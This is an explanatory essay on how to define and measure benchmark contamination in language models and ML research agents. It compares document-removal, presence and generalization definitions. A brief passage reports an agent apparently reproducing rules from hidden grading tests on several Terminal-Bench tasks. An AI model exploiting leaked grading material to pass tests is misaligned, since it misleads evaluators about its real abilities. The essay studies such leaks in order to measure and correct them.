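# Defining benchmark contamination by what a model could do without specific training documents

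## What it means for a success to depend on a training document

Benchmark contamination is a problem in testing language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and researchers use the score to measure a skill such as arithmetic or programming. But language models learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and that text may include the benchmark's questions, its answers, or explanations of how to find them. A model may then score well because it memorized some of this text, even if it would do poorly on new tasks.

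Benchmarks in machine learning (ML) research ask a model to build a predictor from a dataset or to rebuild a published experiment. The answer is a program or method that someone has usually written up, and a competent ML researcher is supposed to know such work. So it is not obvious when a model's familiarity with a published solution invalidates a result. One proposal is to decide by asking whether the model would still have succeeded if particular documents had been missing from its training.

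### How papers, code and notebooks enter training

The first stage of training is pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in passage after passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the true next token slightly more likely each time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, says this stage gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing. The largest of the six was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. A shorter stage, mid-training, continued next-token prediction on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

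Post-training then trains the model further on selected kinds of tasks. In the *K2-Horizon* recipe, the model acts in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine, a verifier scores the outcome, and an update makes successful behavior more likely. In a last round, the model learns to imitate worked demonstrations.

Every training passage changes the same parameters, so the model doesn't store documents separately. It can reproduce some passages almost word for word, while others only slightly change what it tends to write. Most of the difficulty in what follows arises because nobody can inspect the trained model and tell which document supports which ability.

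*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose developers published their data mix, gives the proportions for a corpus, or body of training text, of about 6 trillion tokens: 76.1% web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, 13.6% academic PDFs, and smaller shares of other material, including web pages about mathematics. The academic part contains roughly 84 million documents. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) lists web pages, public code from the hosting site GitHub, books, academic papers and news. Research papers and the code behind them are thus ordinary training data that no one has to add covertly.

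Training data can also include notebooks, which are files that mix runnable code with written notes. They are the usual format for sharing work on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, started from 3.6 million notebooks that Kaggle had released. They dropped the very short and broken ones, then removed near-duplicates, which eliminated 78% of the rest and left 580,000. A cut that large suggests that Kaggle users borrow heavily from one another. Where they could, the team also put the title and description of the relevant dataset at the top of the notebook, and for a smaller number they added the column names and four sample rows. A single training document could therefore contain a problem and a sample of its data, followed by somebody's solution.

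A solution can also reach a model less directly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that keep a problem's structure but change its wording, along with question-and-answer sets used in later training. The *K2-Horizon* team used another model to generate about 3.2 trillion tokens of new text from documents retrieved from its own corpus, so the substance of a solution could reach a model in rewritten form. It also built some of its mid- and post-training tasks from research papers and Kaggle competitions. "Training" therefore has to cover every stage, because a solution that developers keep out of pretraining may still be introduced later.

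### Two kinds of ML research task

The first kind of task is a Kaggle-style competition. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into an offline test for AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands and write and execute code. The agent gets the competition's description and dataset. In the main experiments, it had up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor to train its own model and submit a file of predictions. Grading code scores the predictions on held-out examples, whose correct labels the agent never receives, and ranks the score on the original human leaderboard. In a competition with a thousand teams or more, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%.

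Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a competition closes. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set for MLE-bench from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. This keeps the task close to the original, but the "hidden" labels were once posted on a public website, and the team accepts that a model may have trained on them.

In a replication task, the agent must instead reproduce the results of a published paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives a paper, with some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code from scratch, including one script that runs all the experiments. The testers run that script on a clean machine, and a language model grades the outcome against a rubric that the agent has not seen. Each rubric is a tree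 of requirements, and together the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 individually gradable items. Each item tests whether the code for a step looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the resulting numbers match the paper's. The replication score is the weighted share of items that pass.

Published knowledge helps on both tests. Kaggle winners commonly post accounts of their methods, and the MLE-bench team took care to make its new test sets resemble the old ones, so a method that won the original competition will probably still score well. In PaperBench, the agent is given the paper but lacks the details the paper leaves out. The authors' code supplies much of that detail, and it is online for almost all of the 20 papers. The code would not earn a full score by itself, because these codebases often fail to replicate the entire paper, as Starace and colleagues found, and they do not include the script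 the benchmark requires. A model that had memorized one would still have a large advantage on the items that require correct code.

An MLE-bench agent may not look up solutions online or write predictions directly from its own knowledge, and a PaperBench agent may not open the authors' repository. These rules apply only during the run, so they do not affect what a model learned in training. Starace and colleagues concede that models trained on large corpora "may have internalized solutions". They thought this unlikely for the models of early 2025, given how recent the papers were, but expected it might become an issue for later models.

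A test can, in principle, reward reading and still be a good test. A person who had never read a textbook, a software manual or another competitor's notebook would also do badly at Kaggle. *General ML competence* is the skill that carries over to ML tasks whose answers the model has not seen. Models learn it from a great many documents, and it is what these benchmarks are meant to measure. The concern about contamination is limited to a much smaller set, the *target documents*, which are the particular papers, repositories, notebooks or posts whose effect on a given success is in question.

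### One notebook and three explanations

Suppose competitors must make a diagnosis from medical scans. The winner noticed that several scans come from the same patient, and kept each patient's scans together when splitting the data into one set for fitting the model and another for checking it. A competitor who divides a patient's scans between the two sets will get an inflated score on the second set and choose the wrong model. Years later, an agent whose training corpus included the winner's notebook enters the competition and takes a medal with code that also keeps each patient's scans together.

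*Exposure* is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, whatever their effect. In this story, anyone with access to the corpus could confirm exposure by finding the notebook, but that would not show how the agent won its medal.

The agent may have copied the notebook from memory. *Recall* means producing an answer, or most of it, from a stored copy of text seen in training. Language models can do this. Chan and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4, given the first few rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset about *Titanic* passengers, could continue with several more. An agent that recalls the notebook would write much the same program, perhaps with the variables renamed.

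The agent may instead have learned from that notebook without copying its code. Its program might look nothing like the winner's, use a different kind of model and be twice as long, yet still keep each patient's scans together because training on the notebook taught it to. Comparing the two programs would show little sign of this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks, which look for copied code, do not reliably detect the reuse of "high-level strategies".

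The third possibility is that the notebook made no difference. Keeping related examples together is standard advice, and a model with good general ML skills might have followed it and won even if the notebook had never existed.

*Dependence* separates this last case from the other two. It is the drop in success rate between a model trained with the target documents and an otherwise identical model trained without them. Suppose each model attempts the competition a hundred times. If the first wins 60 medals and the second wins 20, dependence is 40 percentage points. If the second wins 59, dependence is only 1 point, even though the first model's exposure is unchanged. People ask whether a particular success depended on a document, but an experiment can only measure success rates. Even with 60 medals against 20, no one can tell which 40 the notebook made possible.

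A success can depend on a training document that the agent does not recall, as in the second explanation. An agent can also copy a solution it recalls but could have worked out unaided, and then its success does not depend on the document. Seeing the agent copy therefore shows where the answer came from on that occasion, but not whether the agent needed the notebook.

### The standard, its rivals and a misleading word

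Under the *document-removal standard*, a success is contaminated if it would not have occurred without the target documents in training. The medal won by copying is therefore contaminated if the agent would otherwise have failed, and so is the medal won with a technique that the agent could have learned only from that notebook. The medal that the agent would have won anyway is not contaminated.

Two other definitions are in use. One defines contamination as exposure to benchmark material in training. The remedy is to search the corpus for that material and delete it, as the *K2-Horizon* team did for the benchmarks on which it reports scores. All three versions of the medal are contaminated under this definition. The other, which Chan and colleagues adopt from Dekoninck and colleagues, defines contamination as artificially inflated benchmark performance that does not carry over to other tasks.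 Under this definition, the medal won with a learned technique appears uncontaminated, provided the agent can also use the technique on data it has never seen. The removal standard and the second definition disagree most sharply about this case.

Discussions of the removal standard often use the word "counterfactual", meaning contrary to fact, to describe changes to a model's training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) gave the word this sense for language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, which asks how a model's predictions change if a particular document is left out of its training set. Their basic measure concerns how well the model predicts the document's own text. An extension covers the document's effect on other text, which is closer to the effect of a notebook on a competition. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization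 from Generalization* (2026) interprets a large gap between performance with and without the document to mean that the model does well on the text because it trained on it.

Another line of research uses the same word for an altered test. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took tasks that models did well and changed the rules. They asked for addition in base 9, where 8 plus 1 is written 10, and for programs in an imaginary version of Python that counts the items in a list from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and the other models they tried did consistently worse on these variants than on the familiar versions. These experiments changed only the questions, not the training data.

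The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same skill. A model that adds well in base 10 but badly in base 9 has probably learned something narrow, which counts against it in the test of Wu and colleagues. But so many web pages contain examples of base-10 addition that removing any one of them would almost certainly not change the model's score, so by the removal standard its success does not depend on that page.

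## The case for defining contamination by what would happen without the documents

The idea of judging a training example by what happens in its absence comes from research on image classifiers. A classifier that correctly labels a training photo "bobsled" may have learned what bobsleds look like, or it may have stored the answer for that one photo, and its output is the same either way. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, separated the two cases with a definition that Feldman had proposed earlier. The definition takes the probability that the classifier gets the photo right after training on the full dataset and subtracts the probability that it gets the photo right after training on the same dataset without that photo. For a typical photo the difference is close to zero, because the classifier can learn the same thing from many other photos. For an odd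 or mislabeled photo it can be close to 1.

Feldman and Zhang then applied the same subtraction to pairs of photos, to measure how much one training photo helps with a different photo in the test set. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, 1,462 test photos (2.92% of the test set) got a sizable boost from at least one training photo, and 1,298 of those got it from only one. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same series, which is contamination in the everyday sense. They found these pairs from changes in accuracy, without comparing the pictures.

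### From images to text

Zhang and colleagues carried the definition over to language models under the name *counterfactual memorization*. For a document *x*, it is

> mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*), where *S* contains *x*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*), where *S* does not contain *x*]

*S* is a random subset of the training documents, *A* is the training procedure, and *A*(*S*) is the model it produces from *S*. *M* is a score for how well that model predicts *x*. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicted correctly from the preceding text. E is the average over many random subsets and over the chance variation in training. The models trained on subsets containing *x* are its *IN models*, and the rest are its *OUT models*.

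The effect of *x* is hard to measure by training one model with it and one without. Two training runs differ by chance, usually by more than one document can account for, and every document would need its own pair of models. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. For each document, they compared the roughly 100 models trained on it with the roughly 300 that were not, using the same 400 models every time. All the other documents vary at random on both sides of each comparison, so their effects largely average out. For a dataset of 50,000 photos, Feldman and Zhang calculated that training separate models for each photo would take millions of runs, whereas reusing models let them do it with 4,000.

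The resulting scores suit a definition of contamination, because knowledge that many documents share counts for little. A report on stock options that a news site had generated from a template scored 0.036, since the corpus contained many like it, while a particular soup recipe scored 0.58. By this measure a model pays no penalty for having read textbooks. (A text with many near-copies also scores low, which is awkward if every copy contains the answer to a benchmark task.)

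Zhang and colleagues call a document's effect on another text *counterfactual influence*, and they compute it with the same formula, except that *M* scores the second text. A training article raised accuracy on an identical article in the test data by 0.38. The effect was 0.07 between two differently worded reports of one hockey game, and any single training document had almost no effect on a randomly chosen test article.

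### From one document to an agent's success

Two changes turn this into a measure for ML research tasks. The single document becomes a set of target documents, *T*, and the prediction score becomes an agent's success rate on a task, *t*. If *D* is the full training data, then

> dependence(*T*, *t*) = P(success on *t* after training on *D*) − P(success on *t* after training on *D* without *T*)

A success is contaminated under the document-removal standard if the training documents *T* made it possible. The success rates with and without *T* can both be measured in principle, although retraining a large model is expensive.

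Suppose an agent wins a medal in 60% of its attempts when its model has trained on the winning notebook and the write-ups that followed it, and in 25% when the model has not. Dependence is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. Out of every 100 attempts, at least 35 of the 60 medals (58%) would not have been won without the documents. The true share could be higher, because the second model may win on some attempts where the first would have failed, and fewer than 25 of the original 60 medals would then remain. With 100 attempts per model, sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.48 around the 0.35, which does not account for differences between training runs.

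A pool of models like that of Zhang and colleagues doesn't necessarily show the effect of removing a set of documents. If each of five documents appears in a random quarter of the training subsets, all five appear together in about one subset in a thousand, so a pool of 400 models would probably contain no such case. The experimenter has to include or exclude the whole set together. Feldman and Zhang did this with CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos. They removed every training photo that had strongly helped the model classify some test photo, then retrained. Accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38% on the affected test photos, but only from 76.06% to 73.52% on the whole test set. A benchmark's average score can therefore barely change even when some of its items depend heavily on the removed material.

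### Choices left to the experimenter

A figure like 0.35 depends on several decisions, starting with what to put in *T*. It could contain only the winner's notebook, or also the notebooks that borrowed from it, or every notebook from competitions of the same kind. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks as direct, derivative, temporal, distributional or acquired. A model picks up acquired leaks during the evaluation itself, so changing the training data would not remove them, and the removal standard does not cover them.

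An experiment by Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, shows how much the choice of documents in *T* can matter. They fine-tuned (trained further) one version of Llama 3 on general instructions mixed with questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and another version on general instructions alone. The first version scored 99% on the leaked questions and the second scored 47%. On other TruthfulQA questions, which neither version had trained on, they scored 93% and 45%. If *T* contains only copies of the question under test, there is nothing to remove for these other questions, so dependence is zero. If *T* contains everything that leaked from the benchmark, dependence is 48 percentage points. Chai and colleagues count this gain on untrained questions as contamination, while Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the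 training data*, count such spillover as generalization and leave it in the score. For ML research tasks, the same disagreement will arise over notebooks from neighboring competitions and over documents that taught the model a method without containing the answer.

An experimenter also has to decide what, if anything, replaces the removed documents. Removing a few notebooks barely changes the size of a pretraining corpus, but it could noticeably shorten a brief round of post-training. For this reason, Chai and colleagues gave both versions the same number of examples. When Feldman and Zhang removed the most heavily memorized 32% of ImageNet's training photos, accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, but removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. Most of the loss came from having fewer photos, though without the random comparison an experimenter would have attributed all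 of it to removing the memorized ones.

The stage of training also matters, because *T* may be absent from post-training while the model still retains information from it from pretraining. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes five pairs of training runs that continue from one small public model, with benchmark questions added to one run in each pair. The original model might already have seen those questions, so the paper claims to measure only the *incremental* effect of the added exposure. That effect is legitimate to measure, but it could be near zero for a notebook the model had already learned thoroughly. It would then be little evidence of what the model could do without the notebook.

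The outcome could be any medal, a gold medal, a leaderboard rank or a replication score, and a document may affect one of these but not another. Whatever the outcome, a single attempt is a poor measure of it. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same uncontaminated model twice on 1,319 school math problems. With one answer per problem in each run, the two runs differed by 0.190 per problem on average. With 50 answers per problem, the difference shrank to 0.041. Making 50 attempts takes little compute for a math problem but a lot for a competition that allows 24 hours per attempt.

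Finally, the definition has to specify how large a drop counts as contamination. The strictest standard requires success to fall to zero, so an agent that still wins 25% of the time without the documents would not count as contaminated, while a lenient one counts any reliable drop. Feldman and Zhang counted effects of 0.15 or more, partly because their estimates were repeatable at that cutoff. Two independent runs found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, with about 82% in common. A threshold like that reflects the precision of the measurement as much as any view about harm. Reporting the drop itself is better where possible, but a leaderboard operator who must accept or reject an entry still needs a cutoff.

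### Exposure that changes nothing

The main argument for accepting all these choices is that exposure is a very poor guide to how far a score is wrong. Much of the evidence that made this argument familiar dates from 2024 and concerns models that newer ones have long since replaced.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, used the *estimated performance gain* to measure the effect of leaked test questions. They searched the training corpus for token sequences that also occur in the benchmark and flagged the questions with enough overlap. The gain is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the unflagged questions. They flagged up to about half of the questions in two commonsense reasoning benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, and found no measurable gain on either for any of the seven models they tested.

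Meta's developers used the same measure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and estimated a gain of only 0.8 to 1.6 points across three model sizes. For PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they flagged 55% and estimated a gain of about 8 points. The gain equals the flagged share multiplied by the difference in score between flagged and unflagged questions, so the models scored only 2 or 3 points higher on the flagged questions in Natural Questions, compared with about 15 points higher in PiQA. The developers chose the overlap threshold that gave the largest gain, so a different threshold would not have produced a larger estimate for Natural Questions.

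Exposure can still inflate scores substantially. Singh and colleagues estimated gains of 18 points on a programming benchmark and 25 on a set of hard reasoning tasks for the largest model in their study, and concluded that developers had often underestimated the problem. The comparison between Natural Questions and PiQA supports only the narrower claim that two benchmarks can have nearly the same exposure and very different inflation.

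Estimated performance gain is also a poor substitute for removing the documents, because it compares scores on different questions, and the flagged ones may be easier. Wei and colleagues checked this with pairs of models that had the same training, except that one of each pair had also trained on benchmark questions. The model without that extra training, the clean twin, shows what the other's score should have been. They simulated tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic and professional subjects, in which 30% of the questions had leaked. When the clean twin found the leaked questions easy, the uncorrected score was typically wrong by only 0.5 points, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. A correction that dropped suspect questions, with a cutoff chosen to maximize estimated performance gain, was wrong by 14.8 points. When the leaked questions were hard, the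 uncorrected score was wrong by 29.2 points, and the corrected score was still wrong by 15.3.

As of 2026, I think these results are the best evidence for the removal standard, because they show that throwing out exposed items can do more damage than the exposure did.

 

A newer paper, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; a different Singh), argues that contamination is "an intervention with a measurable causal effect" and that evidence of exposure cannot establish the size of that effect. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answers were set by a private list, so a model could not work them out through skill. Singh trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, on the answers to half the tasks, and a second adapter on the answers to the other half. Each task could then be compared between an adapter that had seen its answer and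 one that had not.

Each answer appeared 64 times in training, yet accuracy rose only from about 25%, the level of guessing, to between 28% and 36%. The gains ranged from 3.22 to 10.66 points across two models and two programming languages. Anyone who counts exposure alone would mark all four cases as equally and completely contaminated. The exact gains depend on the set-up, since Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength and trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each case. The design also does not test the situation that matters most for ML research, in which a capable agent could have found the answer without seeing it.

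### Decontamination and the clean model's score

Researchers who try to repair contaminated scores largely agree on the target. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) defines an uncontaminated model as one whose training corpus does not include the test set. Chai and colleagues aim to make a contaminated model's test performance match that of an ideal clean model. They use a form of *inference-time decontamination*, which changes how a model runs during the test but not its parameters.

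The method adds a small disturbance to the numbers that represent each question inside the model. A separate network learns to choose disturbances that make the model's answers resemble those of a less contaminated version. On the leaked TruthfulQA questions, Llama 3's score fell from 99% to 54%, close to the clean version's 47%. The method was less successful on leaked MMLU questions, where the score fell from 92% to 74%, compared with 58% for the clean version. It also lowered the model's score on unrelated questions by 3 or 4 points.

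Hou and colleagues accept the clean model as the target but object to matching only its average score. A method could match that average while getting every question wrong, if it left scores too high on half the questions and pushed them equally far too low on the other half. They found something close to this in LNE-blocking, an earlier method that estimates how contaminated each question is and suppresses the model's most likely answers accordingly. It brought the average to within 0.02 of the clean model's, compared with 0.32 without treatment. But when they compared the models question by question, giving equal weight to each level of difficulty, the error was 0.29, hardly better than the untreated 0.33.

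Their own method, RailCap, detects when an answer reverts to the model's single most likely wording and caps the probability of the next word in that wording at the runner-up's. It reduced the question-by-question error to 0.19, the lowest of the methods they compared but still well above zero. On a benchmark of 75 competitions, errors of this kind could leave the overall medal rate looking correct while crediting the agent with medals it won because of a notebook and denying it others it could have won unaided.

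## Two rival definitions, by presence in the training data and by failure to generalise

The removal standard compares a model with a version of it that usually nobody has trained. The two rival definitions don't require that comparison. Under the *presence definition*, a benchmark is contaminated if the training data included a test item or a close copy of one. Under the *generalization definition*, it is contaminated if the model does worse on similar tests.

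### Searching the training data

Developers usually look for benchmark items by n-gram matching, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. The *K2-Horizon* team adapted an open tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which works as follows:

1. Split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a reading passage.
2. Build an index of the n-grams in the items. For questions, the team used runs of eight tokens instead of the tool's default of five, so that a match requires a longer overlap.
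3. Look for any of these runs in each training document. When one turns up, extend the match token by token to see how far the copying goes.
4. Score the overlap. Rare runs count for more than common ones, short items need a closer match, and a document gets a lower score for copying a question alone than for copying its answer too.
5. Delete the entire document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

With two datasets still unfinished, the team had found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted documents only for the 18 on which it reported results, so copies of the others may remain. It acknowledges that the search misses paraphrases and translations.

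In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) measured how much such searches miss by checking 16 public collections of math problems, used for training by trial and reward, against six math benchmarks. Two reviewers judged 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems without knowing which search had flagged them. In the collections reserved for the final check, exact matching found only 7% of the confirmed leaks, and adding looser word overlap raised this to 30%. Matching by similarity of meaning found 99% at its loosest setting, but it was far too broad, since 52 of 59 training problems it would have removed from a separate sample were different problems from those in the benchmarks.

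The best rule, which added a language model's judgment, found 98% of the confirmed leaks, and 98% of the pairs it flagged were real leaks. These figures cover only pairs that at least one search had proposed, so they leave out any leaks that every search missed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar procedure for post-training data, in which word overlap and similarity of meaning select the candidates and Claude Opus 4.6 judges them.

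Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as a close copy. Xin's reviewers did not count a problem as a leak if it had the same template but different numbers and a different answer. The decision is harder for ML research tasks, for example when a notebook applies the winning method to the previous year's version of a competition.

The presence definition still has several advantages. Anyone with access to the corpus can check the verdict, and verbatim matching requires no second model for comparison. The verdict also concerns only the test, so nobody has to work out how the model reached its answer or what it would otherwise have done. Similarly, an exam board that learns someone sold the questions the night before will normally cancel the exam without asking which candidates would have passed anyway.

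It makes sense for a developer to be cautious before training and delete suspect documents, because losing a few uncontaminated ones does very little harm. After training, the same caution can make the score less accurate, because a false alarm means throwing out a valid test result.

### Leaks that models reveal themselves

Outsiders can sometimes show that a test item was in the training data without seeing that data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a probe of four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained for chat or agent work. The testers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The testers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or context, and the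 reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, together with the reference programs. It even copied the typo "examble". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

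A match is usually strong evidence that a model trained on the test, but WinoGrande is an exception. Its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one question can predict the other, and all four models reproduced 13 to 14% of the benchmark. A model that reproduces none of a test may still have trained on it.

The probe covers only pretraining, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports signs of leaked tests in a finished agent. On nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to output rules from the hidden grading tests that neither the instructions nor its tools had supplied. Its predecessor appeared to do so on one task.

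The testers adjusted the base models' scores by counting every leaked item as wrong, whereas estimated performance gain drops flagged questions from the total. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

That change is large enough to make the original ranking unreliable, but the new ranking is unreliable too. Giving zero credit is right only if the model would have failed every question it had memorized. It also produces very different scores for the same problems. ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 4% on HumanEval, but only from 85% to 79% on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with stricter tests and different reference programs, few of which ERNIE reproduced in full. ERNIE also scored highest of the four on HellaSwag, PIQA and MATH-500, the three benchmarks from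 which no model reproduced a complete item. It may be a strong model that also trained on the tests, or the probe may have missed leaks in those three. Zero-credit scores can't settle which explanation is right, though a comparison with a clean twin could.

### Comparing one benchmark with another

The definition by failure to generalise comes from *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), which objects to defining contamination by its cause. Users want to know whether a score predicts performance on real tasks, and they can't learn that from whether a test question was in the training data. Training data from the whole internet probably contains examples of almost any task, so it is unclear how closely a document must resemble a test question to count as contamination. A developer can also inflate a score without any leak by training many models and keeping the one that does best on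 the benchmark.

Their method, ConStat, tests a model on the original benchmark and on a *reference benchmark* that measures something similar. The raw difference between the two scores can be misleading, because one benchmark may be harder. For example, Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, cite a reanalysis of ConStat's data in which uncontaminated base models scored about 21 points higher on HellaSwag's original questions than on paraphrases of them.

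ConStat corrects for difficulty by running a group of other models, the *reference models*, on both benchmarks. In its main experiments there were 20. A curve, *H*, converts a score on the reference benchmark into the score that a model of the same rank would get on the original. The estimated inflation is then

> δ = actual score on the original benchmark − *H*(score on the reference benchmark)

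In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The original benchmark is harder, and the curve predicts a score of 37% on it. The model scores 72%, so δ is 35 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, ConStat repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and the reference models.

The calculation uses only test scores, so an outsider can apply it to a model whose training data is secret. It is also hard to evade, because rewording the leaked questions before training on them, which can defeat n-gram matching, is not enough to defeat ConStat. The developer would also have to raise the model's score on the reference benchmark, which, if that benchmark is a good one, means making the model better at the task.

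Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 small models that they had deliberately contaminated. With newly written questions as the reference, ConStat flagged 98% of the models, compared with 71% for the best method that looks for signs that benchmark items were in the training data. Its estimates of how much contamination had inflated the models' scores also closely matched the true values.

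ConStat's result depends heavily on the reference benchmark. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, than its score on another math test predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the difference in format was responsible, because GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning and the other test required an immediate choice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, lists the need for a defensible reference as a limitation of ConStat and notes that ConStat's evidence is statistical, not causal.

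Paraphrases make a particularly weak reference. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on GSM8K questions and found that, relative to questions they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the original wording with the paraphrases would reveal only the remaining 6 points. They estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). Singh likewise found that the gains from planted answers survived changes to both the wording and the structure of a task. Newly written questions avoid this problem because a memorized answer does not help with them.

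Researchers can easily forget to correct for difficulty when tasks are expensive to run. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two agents on 89 coding tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both agents may have overfitted to the original tasks, or the changed tasks may simply be harder. Running a range of other models on both versions would help separate these explanations.

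But ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models, as Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge. Testing each reference model against the rest can reveal one that is unusually contaminated, but not an advantage they all share. This is a serious limitation for ML research tasks, since most developers train on much the same papers and public code.

### Three competitions, three definitions

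Suppose that a benchmark contains three competitions, and that a model trained on a solution to each while its clean twin did not.

In a competition to forecast store sales, the model wins a medal in 80 of 100 attempts and the twin in 79. The winner's notebook was in the model's training data, but the model could have done about as well without it.

In another competition, entrants identify birds from noisy recordings. The winners published a paper on their entry, which introduced a new way to train on noisy sound. The model wins 70 times and the twin wins 30. On new tasks with frogs and insects, the model uses the same method and does as well as its bird score suggests.

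The last task is to diagnose crop diseases from photos, and the training data contained the test labels. The model succeeds 90 times by reproducing those labels, while the twin succeeds 35 times. On new photo tasks, the model does no better than the twin.

| Leaked document | Presence | Failure to generalize | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales notebook | Contaminated | Not contaminated | Not contaminated (1 point) |
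| Bird-call paper | Contaminated | Not contaminated | Contaminated (40 points) |
| Crop labels | Contaminated | Contaminated | Contaminated (55 points) |

The crop labels are an easy case. The sales notebook counts against the presence definition, which would throw out a result that the notebook barely affected. (In practice, an n-gram search for the competition's own text could easily miss both the notebook and the bird-call paper.)

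The bird-call paper is the hard case because whether to accept the medals depends on what the score is for. They correctly predict how well the agent will analyze new recordings, so a biologist who wants it for that purpose should accept them. They should not be accepted as evidence that the agent could have invented the method, because it usually fails without the paper.

One can also object that the removal standard is unfair here, because nobody would accuse a human competitor of cheating for having read the paper. The experimenter can respond by leaving the paper out of the target documents and treating its method as part of general ML competence. That may be reasonable, but it is a decision about what the benchmark should measure, which no retraining experiment can settle.

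Refining the presence definition does not avoid this decision. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as any leak that gives a signal for a correct answer, but exempts task ability learned from other sources. The bird-call paper provides both the signal and the ability. In the taxonomy paper's experiments with GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, training on other examples of the same task often helped about as much as training on the test itself.

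### What each definition misses

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedies fail to stop it. *Direct* contamination means the test item itself was in the training data, and keeping the test private prevents it. In *derivative* contamination, the training data contains the material the item was written from. Their example is a private genetics benchmark based on published case reports. PaperBench has the same weakness, because models could have trained on the papers and the code even if its rubrics had stayed secret.

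*Temporal* contamination occurs when an item asks the model to predict an outcome that was known by the time it was trained. *Distributional* contamination occurs when the items are new, but the model has trained on so many similar ones that it can follow the pattern without the intended reasoning. *Acquired* contamination occurs when the model finds the answer during the test.

Searching for copies of test items can catch only direct contamination. A developer could also search for the sources each item draws on, but then every paper used in a replication benchmark would count as a leak, whether or not it helped the model.

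The generalization definition works well for distributional contamination, which shows up when someone changes the names or numbers in a question. It can also cover acquired contamination, since an agent that finds a public benchmark's answers online will do better on it than on an unpublished reference. It misses derivative contamination if the reference has the same flaw. For example, replication tasks based on other well-known papers would probably be as compromised as PaperBench, so both scores would be inflated and the comparison would look normal. It also misses temporal contamination if the outcomes in the reference benchmark were also known before training.

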